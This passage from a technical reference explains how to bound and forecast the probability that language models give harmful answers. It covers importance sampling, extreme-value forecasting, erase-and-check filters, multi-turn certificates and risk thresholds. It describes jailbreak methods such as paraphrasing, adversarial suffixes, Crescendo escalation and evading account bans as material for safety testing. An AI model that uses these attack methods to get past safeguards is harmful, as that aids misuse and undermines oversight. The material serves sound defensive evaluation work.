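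Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. On a subset of 100 queries, with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original queries and 61 percent of the worst paraphrases. The share rose from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Not every paraphrase kept the exact meaning. In one, the user no longer admits to wanting to trick a shop, so the request looks more innocent.

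Even a precisely measured tiny probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of safety, because another user may ask the same thing in slightly different words. This limitation is especially serious for weapons questions. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four queries, all related to biosecurity, so the experiment left out some of the requests that matter most.

### Why an unbiased estimate is not a bound

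The importance-sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over endless repetitions equals the true probability. But a tester usually has only one set of samples, and a single estimate can be far too low without any warning.

Suppose a model gives a blunt harmful answer once in a million times and a harmful answer wrapped in disclaimers once in 10,000 times. The unsafe version gives the blunt answer half the time but the wrapped one only once in a million times. A tester who draws 500 samples from the unsafe version has a 99.95 percent chance of seeing no wrapped answers, and the estimate will then be about one in a million, roughly 100 times too low. If a wrapped answer does appear, it has a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to 0.2, almost 2,000 times too high. These errors cancel out on average over many tests, but the estimate from any single test will be far off.

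Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the problem as a formula for the variance of the estimate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p^2}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of harmful answers from the unsafe version, and $D$ measures how unevenly that version amplifies different harmful answers. $D$ is zero if the unsafe version makes all of them more probable by the same factor. In the example, $D$ is about 490,000, but a tester who sees only blunt answers would see equal weights and conclude that $D$ is zero. Yang and colleagues stress that testers cannot use the observed weights to certify that the samples cover the harmful answers nobody has seen.

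The problem gets worse with longer answers, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight of a 100-token answer is nearly 14,000. Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn requests to models that do not write out their reasoning first. They give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations, but these cases involve many more tokens and probably less stable weights.

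The estimate supports a weak lower bound. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5 percent of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95 percent lower bound, provided the tester chose the unsafe version before drawing the samples. An estimate of one in 10,000 would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the judge would label at least 5 in a million outputs harmful.

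No similar rule gives a useful upper bound. A tester could cap the weights by blending in enough of the original model. If half of each token's probability comes from the original and the unsafe version influences only the first ten tokens, no weight can exceed $2^{10}$, or 1,024. But the tester would have to allow for unseen harmful answers with that maximum weight, so after a test with no harmful answers, the guaranteed upper bound would be 1,024 times the bound from the same number of ordinary samples. To do better than ordinary sampling, the tester has to know that the unsafe version makes every important kind of harmful answer more probable, which no number of clean results can establish.

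Newer methods improve the estimates without removing this obstacle. Angell and colleagues' method needs some harmful answers to tune its unsafe version, and these can be hard to find when failures are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the unsafe version on a related signal that is easier to measure. To study the destruction of important data, for example, they could use how likely an agent is to write a delete command. They tested the method on events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For events rarer than one in 10 million, such as the appearance of particular tokens, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even so, in the GPT-2 tests with 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. *Weighted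 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of an unsafe version and shifts effort towards partial answers that look likely to lead to the event, but it too produces an estimate rather than a bound.

### Who can run these tests

Angell and colleagues need the model's weights to create an unsafe version. Nazeri and colleagues need the activations to guide their search and the token probabilities to compute the bound. *BEAVER* also needs the token probabilities. For closed models, the options are therefore ordinary sampling by outsiders, tests by the developer, or tests by an auditor with inside access.

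Once someone has found the harmful branches, an auditor who can read the model's token probabilities can check the exact lower bound by recomputing the sum, without repeating the search or trusting the person who did it. An importance-sampling estimate is harder to audit because its main weakness is the answers that the samples missed.

A company's filter may block the harmful answers that the search found, so a bound for the product people use has to cover the model and its filters together, as the C3LLM intervals for Nova Premier do.

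Anyone can run these tests on an open model, but the same access makes the result less relevant to a determined attacker. Someone with the weights can raise the temperature, remove the filters or run the unsafe version directly, instead of waiting for a failure that happens once in ten million tries. The probability of a rare failure matters more for closed models, where the developer controls the settings and attackers have to keep prompting the model until it fails.

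## How repeated attempts and new prompts change the bound

Attackers who cannot change a closed model's settings can still send it thousands of requests, so a bound for one attempt isn't enough to estimate the expected harm. A threat model also has to specify how many attempts attackers make and whether they need to succeed once or many times.

### One success or many

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt obtains a harmful answer, and $N$ the number of attempts. Someone who obtains a working weapon procedure can copy it and pass it on, so a second success adds little. For reusable answers of this kind, the tester needs to bound the chance of at least one success. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so this chance is

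$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Other attacks, such as a fraud in which the model writes new messages to every victim, need fresh help each time. The harm from these attacks grows with the number of successes, so the tester needs to bound the expected number of successes, $Np$.

For $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and $N$ = 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent and the expected number of successes is one. The table shows both quantities for the same $p$ and other numbers of attempts.

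| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The chance of at least one leak and the expected number of leaks are nearly equal while successes are unlikely. Beyond about 10,000 attempts, the chance levels off near certainty while the expected number keeps rising. Some attacks need several successes. An attacker who needs five would get them in 10,000 attempts only about 0.4 percent of the time.

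Both quantities rise with $p$, so a tester can substitute a certificate's upper bound for $p$ to get an upper bound on each for $N$ attempts. Fifty clean trials support an upper bound of 0.071 on the probability of success in one attempt, but 0.52 on the probability of at least one success in ten. To keep the chance of a leak in 10,000 attempts below 1 percent, the developer needs a $p$ of about one in a million, which takes about 3.7 million clean trials to certify.

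### Attempts that affect one another

If each of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of successes is $Np$, even if the attempts are related. The formula for the probability of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^N$, also requires independence. For a certificate over a distribution of prompts, independence means that the attacker draws a new prompt for every attempt. If one prompt in 10,000 always works and the rest never do, an attacker who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, but one who picks a single prompt at random and repeats it 10,000 times has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

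Account bans reduce the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance of success per account is 0.2 percent. An attacker who can open 500 accounts can still make 10,000 attempts, so the threat model should include how hard it is to open new accounts.

Shared jailbreaks make successes cluster. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that works 10 percent of the time, and everyone adopts it halfway through the 10,000 attempts. The expected number of successes rises from one to about 500.

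Attackers also learn from refusals, as C3LLM's adaptive attacker does in a simple way. If attempt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N).$$

An attacker whose chance of success starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises by another 1 in 10,000 after every refusal needs only about 140 attempts to have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The tester can avoid modelling how the chance changes between attempts by treating a whole campaign of attempts as one trial, but must then run many campaigns.

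### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A company may test a thousand prompts before release and receive billions afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate how the model will behave across the larger number, even when the test produces no harmful answer. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. One prompt that the model nearly always refuses might have a probability of one in a million, while another might have a probability of one in a thousand. The test therefore measures how close the model came to failing on each prompt.

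The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. For high scores, they assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

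where $a$ is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is the point at which $S=1/n$, or $\psi=-(\ln n+b)/a$. Converting this back into a probability $Q(n)$ gives

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$, the magnitude of the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 4.5 and then to about 3.4, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is $10^{-3.4}$, or 4 in 10,000. That is over 400 times the highest probability expected in a test of 1,000 prompts.

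The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in large samples. The theory shows that many distributions have tails of this shape, but it doesn't show that a given model's scores do. Jones and colleagues assume that they do, support this by analogy with the regular way models improve during training, and then test the assumption.

### How accurate the forecasts were

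Jones and colleagues chose ten chemical and nine biological topics, including the synthesis of dangerous chemicals. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the dangerous information. The researchers removed prompts that contained the answer's key term, then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

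Jones and colleagues' forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72 percent and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and they made up 34 percent of the total, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

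Jones and colleagues also used the product formula for unequal probabilities to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once. From 1,000 test prompts, they forecast this chance for up to 500,000 prompts, and their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. The chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful answer.

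In these tests, the harmful event was one fixed sentence, because its probability can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. Harmful answers with other wordings were not counted, so the true probability of harmful help is higher. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key term. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. They also predicted 75 percent of the cases in which some prompt in the larger set produced the term more than half the time but no prompt in the small set did.

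The larger sets were at most three orders of magnitude bigger than the small ones. Jones and colleagues think the same line would extend to billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and a line through ten points can be far off over that range. The forecasts also have no confidence level, so they are not certificates. They are more useful as a warning that a model with no failures in a test may still fail when given more prompts. The 2026 paper *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which could make such estimates more cautious.

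### Prompts outside the tested distribution

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, and say that they did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine what happens when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million breaks the model, a test of a million prompts will almost certainly include none of these, while ten billion uses will include about 100. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts, and fitting it more carefully cannot reveal the rare ones.

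Forecasts can fail even when both sets of prompts come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability, across a larger set, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the number of prompts grew only eightfold. They propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

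Angell and colleagues report better results with extreme value theory. They used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded harmful queries to forecast the risk on the other 70 percent, and found the forecasts reliable. But the set contains 25 wordings of each of 309 queries, and a random split puts wordings of the same query in both parts. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a forecast holds for new wordings of the same queries.

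An attacker has every reason to look for unfamiliar ones. If a share $s$ of real attempts uses an untested method with harm rate $r$, the overall rate is

$$(1-s)p+sr.$$

If attempts with familiar prompts succeed at a rate of $p$ = 1 in 1,000, a new method that works half the time ($s = 0.5$) and makes up 1 percent of attempts ($r = 0.01$) raises the overall rate to about 6 in 1,000. The tester has no data on $r$, so the only safe assumption is $r = 1$. The bound then cannot fall below $s$, however many tests the developer runs on familiar prompts.

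### Bounds for every input in a set

Some certificates cover every input in a defined set, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, the erase-and-check method, which defends against attackers who add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request.

The method puts a safety filter in front of the model. For additions at the end of a message, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit $d$, and runs the filter on the full message and on every shortened version. It blocks the message if the filter flags any of them. When the attacker has added no more than $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. So if $P$ is a random harmful request and $\alpha$ the added string,

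$$\Pr[\text{the method blocks } P+\alpha]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{the filter flags } P]$$

for every $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens.

The tester therefore needs to measure only the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured this on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92 percent of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on other requests from the same list, caught all 120 requests in its test. That perfect score is still subject to sampling error, and if the 120 requests were a random sample, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share DistilBERT misses would be 3.0 percent.

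The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If tokens can be added only at the end, the method needs just $d$ extra checks. If they can be scattered anywhere, it has to try every combination, and a 20-token message has about 60,000 versions with one to six tokens erased. With DistilBERT, raising the limit from two scattered tokens to six increased the time per message from 0.32 to 28 seconds. More checks also make the filter more likely to block a harmless message, though the Llama 2 version still let 97 percent of harmless messages through when checking for up to 20 tokens added at the end.

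### Guarantees over several turns

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published multi-turn certificates that extend this approach to whole conversations, with an attacker who may change a few characters per message. They prove that no bound better than multiplying the worst-case safety of each turn holds for every possible system. To improve on that bound, they need assumptions about how conversations behave. Besides grouping similar conversations, they assume "safety persistence", which concerns a conversation's margin, or its distance from the unsafe region in embedding space.

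Under safety persistence, each turn has a probability of at least $\beta$ of staying safe and keeping at least a fixed share of the margin, whatever the permitted attacker does. The probability of staying safe for $k$ turns is then at least $\beta^k$. This improves the bound only if $\beta$ is larger than the worst-case probability of staying safe on each turn. For Llama 2 7B, $\beta$ was estimated at 0.79 and the worst-case probability at 0.78, so persistence alone raised the five-turn bound from 0.29 to 0.31. Combining persistence with the groups raised it to 0.36.

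The table gives the combined lower bounds on the probability of staying safe for up to five changed characters per message. It also shows the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe under a scripted version of Crescendo, an attack that moves step by step from innocent questions to harmful ones.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Crescendo test, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Crescendo test, 10 turns |
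|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Even the best bound allows a 45 percent chance of a harmful answer within five turns. The requests were about violence, illegal activities and hate speech, and the answers were labelled using a keyword list.

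Liu and colleagues point out that the safety rate measured in tests was always above the bound. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a fixed script is not the worst possible attacker. They put the 95 percent margin of error at 5 percentage points or less, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for 55 safe conversations out of 100 is 0.45 to 0.65. The tested rates remain above the bounds even with this wider margin.

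The inputs to the bounds are a bigger problem. The definition calls for the worst permitted edit, but Liu and colleagues estimate safety within each group from the share of safe answers to 100 randomly edited prompts. Those 100 could easily leave out an edit that always produces an unsafe answer. They also form the groups from safe conversations only, and attackers may steer a conversation in a direction that none of these took. In many practical cases, their formula for deriving persistence from the model itself gives $\beta=0$.

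### Attackers outside the sets

The multi-turn guarantee excludes reworded requests, and rewording also defeats erase-and-check, which can recover the original request only if the attacker left it intact. Translating the request, hiding it in a story or spreading it over several innocent questions defeats erase-and-check too. None of these methods needs technical skill. Liu and colleagues cite success rates above 70 percent for human testers against deployed defences, and near-perfect rates for the original Crescendo attack in fewer than ten turns.

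Certificates that cover only narrow sets of prompts, such as those with added tokens or typing errors, are still useful against automated attacks that add meaningless strings, which can otherwise produce endless variations. But they don't bound the risk from a patient person who asks in different ways. A certificate over varied conversations is more relevant to that attacker.

### What ends a certificate

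A certificate applies to the system that the tester sampled. Its interval no longer holds if the company retrains the model, changes the sampling settings, or adds a tool such as web search, which can give the model information it lacked during the test. Changing the filter also invalidates the certificate when it covers the model and filter together. With erase-and-check, the guarantee depends only on the filter, so the developer can replace the model and keep the certificate, but has to measure a retrained filter again.

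A small update to a model probably leaves its harm rate about the same, but data from the old version cannot prove this. A quick retest reliably detects only common failures. If an update raises the rate to 1 in 100, a sample of 300 conversations has a 95 percent chance of showing at least one harmful answer. If the rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the same sample has a 97 percent chance of showing none. Certificates for very rare harms therefore require extensive testing to renew as well as to obtain, and companies that update their models every few weeks may never have a current one. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability among real prompts, which could give some warning before a failure occurs.

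When attackers find a better method, the tested distribution no longer represents them, even though the system hasn't changed. The developer then has to add the method to the threat model and test again. A certificate should therefore state the test date, the attacks covered, and the model version and settings.

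## How small the probability must be, and when a bound is worth having

Whether a certificate's bound is low enough depends on how many people try to get a harmful answer, what that answer allows them to do, and how much risk society accepts. Knowing the attack, the judge and the test date may not be enough to decide.

### From harmful answers to expected catastrophes

Let $N$ be the number of malicious attempts in a year, $p$ the chance that one attempt obtains a harmful answer, and $c$ the chance that such an answer leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The expected number of extra catastrophes a year is then $Npc$. If a regulator or company sets a limit $T$ on this number, the tolerable probability, which is the highest rate of harmful answers that keeps the expected harm within the limit, is

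$$p_{\text{tolerable}}=\frac{T}{Nc}.$$

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose $T$ is 1 in 10,000 a year, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to an extra catastrophe. The tolerable probability is then 1 in 10,000 per attempt, and certifying it takes about 37,000 trials without a harmful answer. The table shows the effect of changing only $c$.

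| Chance that a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe | Tolerable probability | Harmless trials needed (two-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 368 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 37,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3.7 million |

Changing $c$ by a factor of 100 changes the size of the test by the same factor, which matters far more than the choice of confidence level. Changing $N$ has the same effect, but $c$ is usually harder to estimate. A company can count suspicious requests on its own service, but nobody has observed thousands of attempts to turn a chatbot's answer into a weapon.

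$Nc$ is the expected number of extra catastrophes per year if the model answered every malicious request. In the first example it is one. If $Nc$ is below $T$, the tolerable probability is above 1, and the developer does not need a bound.

The three inputs must be defined consistently. When one reusable answer is enough, $N$ can reasonably count attackers, but $p$ must then be the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once. $c$ must be averaged over successful attempts only. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attempts come from skilled attackers, who obtain an answer 1 percent of the time and can turn it into a catastrophe 10 percent of the time, and the other 990 attempts always fail. Averaged over all attempts, $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $c$ is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm appears to be at the limit of 1 in 10,000. The true figure is $10\times0.01\times0.1$, or 1 in 100.

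### Choosing the limit

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares such limits with the capability thresholds that AI companies mostly use. Other industries have long had risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

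A developer can't determine $T$ just by copying another industry, because the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. With the $N$ and $c$ of the first example, the tolerable probability equals $T$. The developer would then need between 3.7 million and 370 billion harmless trials, and the larger number is far more than anyone could sample.

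Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. These thresholds directly concern harm to society, and they can use the same unit for different dangers, which helps a company divide its safety effort sensibly. A company that sets its limit in advance also has less room to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The main drawback is that risks from advanced AI are extremely hard to estimate, because there are few past incidents to learn from. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and someone has to make difficult moral choices, such as how much to value a life. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping companies set capability thresholds.

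Whoever sets the limit must also specify which scenarios it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. If $T$ covers ten equally risky routes to a biological attack, each route is allowed a tenth of $T$, and certifying each one takes ten times as many trials as it would if $T$ applied to that route alone.

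Some people reject such arithmetic for the worst harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would give an infinite expected harm. The formula above avoids this problem by limiting how often a defined catastrophe may happen, without putting a value on its harm, though someone still has to choose $T$. Another option is a red line, an absolute ban on certain outcomes, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. A red line can forbid a company to release a model that helps people make weapons, but no test can show that the probability of a harmful answer is zero, so an inspector enforcing the ban would still need a maximum acceptable probability.

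### What companies have stated

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI, for example, puts numbers on severe harm but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. The paper also found no measurable limit for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent.

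xAI seems to have come closer than this finding suggests. According to the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company planned to keep its answer rate on restricted queries below 1 in 20, but didn't specify whether that meant with or without jailbreaks. At 1,000 attempts a year, a rate of 1 in 20 means 50 harmful answers. To stay within a $T$ of 1 in 10,000, $c$ could then be no higher than 2 in a million. In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but its description of those criteria contains no number.

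The value of $c$ also depends on what would have happened without the model, and companies disagree about that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers increasingly measure added risk against a baseline but choose different baselines. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and each assumes that an attacker it refuses will get the same help from the other. Each can then set $c$ close to zero and conclude that it may answer every request. Koessler and colleagues warn of this kind of reasoning, in which companies behave recklessly partly because they expect competitors to.

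### Quantitative models of misuse

Researchers have begun to estimate inputs like $N$ and $c$. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The product of the first two factors is $N$. The last two correspond to $c$, but with a loss in dollars instead of a single catastrophe.

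Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. They drew many random values from the estimated ranges to get a distribution of yearly losses. Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts.

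In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected losses, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. No single factor explained most of the increase or most of the uncertainty, so better knowledge of $c$ alone would not make such estimates reliable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

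Murray and colleagues leave $p$ out of their models. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because even leading AI systems remain open to jailbreaks. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and this factor will matter more as safeguards improve. A certificate could give an upper bound on it if the simulated attackers resemble the real ones.

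*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to propose common limits for several companies. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. It then adjusts the result for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and open weights can count as more because users can remove the safeguards.

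Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative assumptions. Even the current cost of cybercrime, for which they had outside data, has a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number. This is a serious gap because biological weapons could cause some of the largest losses.

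### The objection of false precision

Critics can fairly object that a tolerable probability of 1 in 10,000 looks as well founded as the Clopper–Pearson bound beside it, although it comes from dividing a politically chosen figure by the product of two guesses. The guesses may also be biased. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate a danger because of a recent, well-publicised failure or because people discuss it a lot.

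Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already decide what risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, but without saying so. That decision still involves guesses even if nobody writes down $N$ and $c$. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes building such estimates into Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers can update as evidence comes in.

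These replies justify using the formula to organise an argument, but not as a pass mark. The 95 percent confidence applies only to the bound on $p$. Once a tester multiplies that bound by guessed values of $N$ and $c$, the result has no confidence level.

It is often better to start with the certified bound and work out how large $Nc$ can be. Suppose a developer has certified a bound of 1 in 1,000 and $T$ is 1 in 10,000 a year. The bound is low enough if $Nc$ is at most 0.1, meaning that the same model without any refusals would cause no more than one extra catastrophe a decade. Experts can debate whether that is true without first agreeing on $N$ and $c$ separately.

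Experience will not settle the debate quickly. If an equally capable model answered every request for a year and no catastrophe followed, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate would still be about three a year, assuming catastrophes occur independently.

### Safety cases based on attackers' effort

A developer can also estimate how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for a hypothetical AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit.

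In their example, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to large-scale harm. Red team members try to get the model to answer the requests, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after a given time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around account bans, and the developer adds that time.

An "uplift model" then converts time into risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year, where an attempt means that a novice works on the project for more than two weeks. Let $D$ be the expected damage from a success and $w(t)$ the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend. If $s_0(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$ without the assistant and $s_1(t)$ the chance with the safeguarded assistant, the added risk is

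$$aD\int_0^\infty\left[s_1(t)-s_0(t)\right]w(t)\,dt.$$

To find $s_1$, the developer takes the success curve for an assistant without safeguards and delays it by the time the red team needed to get past the safeguards. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model would need 20 days and 100 requests to have a 1 percent chance of success. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance. If few novices would persist that long, the safeguards prevent most of the added harm, even though a novice could eventually get every request answered.

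A certificate misses this deterrent effect because it counts successes but not the work they took. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 167 hours of typing per success for someone who makes one attempt a minute, but only 50 minutes for a program that sends 200 prompts a minute. Human red-teamers also change their approach as they learn, while the simulated attackers in published certificates adapt only in simple ways.

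Clymer and colleagues also plan for safeguards that suddenly fail. They simulated the release of a jailbreak that works on every request and found that, with their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. A developer that can respond within one month would have time to fix the safeguards or restrict access. The argument is much weaker when an attacker can do serious damage within days or needs only a few requests. It is hard to make when harm can come about in many different ways.

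The red team's results have no confidence level, because its members are not a random sample of attackers. Clymer and colleagues want them to be more skilled than the average novice, so that the estimate is cautious. The developer still has to guess the number of attempts, the damage and the limit, so the objection of false precision applies here too. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally more helpful than no model.

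### Five tests for a useful bound

Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta have criteria for deciding which risks to track. The five tests below address the narrower question of whether a probability bound on harmful answers is a good way to control a risk. They are this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard.

1. The loss is too large to learn from incidents. When harms are small and frequent, a developer can count them after release and improve the safeguards. When the first incident could kill thousands, the evidence has to come beforehand.
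2. A judge can recognise the harmful answer. Otherwise the bound describes the judge's labels and has little to do with danger.
3. The answer is a substantial part of what the attacker lacks. If the attacker would still need rare materials or years of practice, $c$ is small and even a high rate of harmful answers may be tolerable.
4. Testers can model the attacker's behaviour. They need a plausible range for the number of attempts and a distribution of conversations that includes the methods attackers would use.
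5. Refusal does not cost too much legitimate use. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. Among a billion harmless requests a year, it would block a million in order to stop at most 1,000 malicious ones. That may be a reasonable price for preventing a massacre, but not for preventing petty theft.

A harm can pass some tests only partly, and the tests serve different purposes. A low bound has a clear meaning only if a harmful answer can be recognised and the model of the attacker is credible. Whether a meaningful bound is worth the thousands or millions of trials it takes depends on the size of the loss, how much the attacker needs help, and the downside of refusing.

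### Ordinary crime and mass persuasion

Ordinary illegal activity, such as smuggling cash or stealing freight, does not meet the size criterion because individual losses are limited. Police and insurers record many of these losses, so companies can learn from incidents. A judge can usually recognise instructions for a theft, but such instructions are often public, and a thief is more likely to lack an opportunity or an accomplice than instructions. Refusing these requests also affects novelists, lawyers and people trying to protect their property.

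A bound could be loose here, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose people make a million such requests a year, and one answer in 1,000 leads to an extra theft worth 1,000 dollars. Claude Sonnet 4's highest median upper bound on illegal activities in the C3LLM tests was 13.7 percent. Even if the model answered that share of requests, the expected loss would be about 137,000 dollars a year. A certificate would add little to an ordinary attack success rate and a count of reported misuse. Organised fraud can cause much larger losses in total, but these build up over many incidents that a company can monitor.

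Mass persuasion could pass the test of size, since a campaign that changes the result of an election may do irreversible damage. It fails to justify a formal bound mainly because a judge cannot recognise the harmful answer. A message written for a deceptive campaign can be identical to one written for an honest campaign, and the harm comes from false identities, coordination and volume. Koessler and colleagues class disinformation among hard-to-measure harms, and say that regulators and companies first need to develop suitable metrics.

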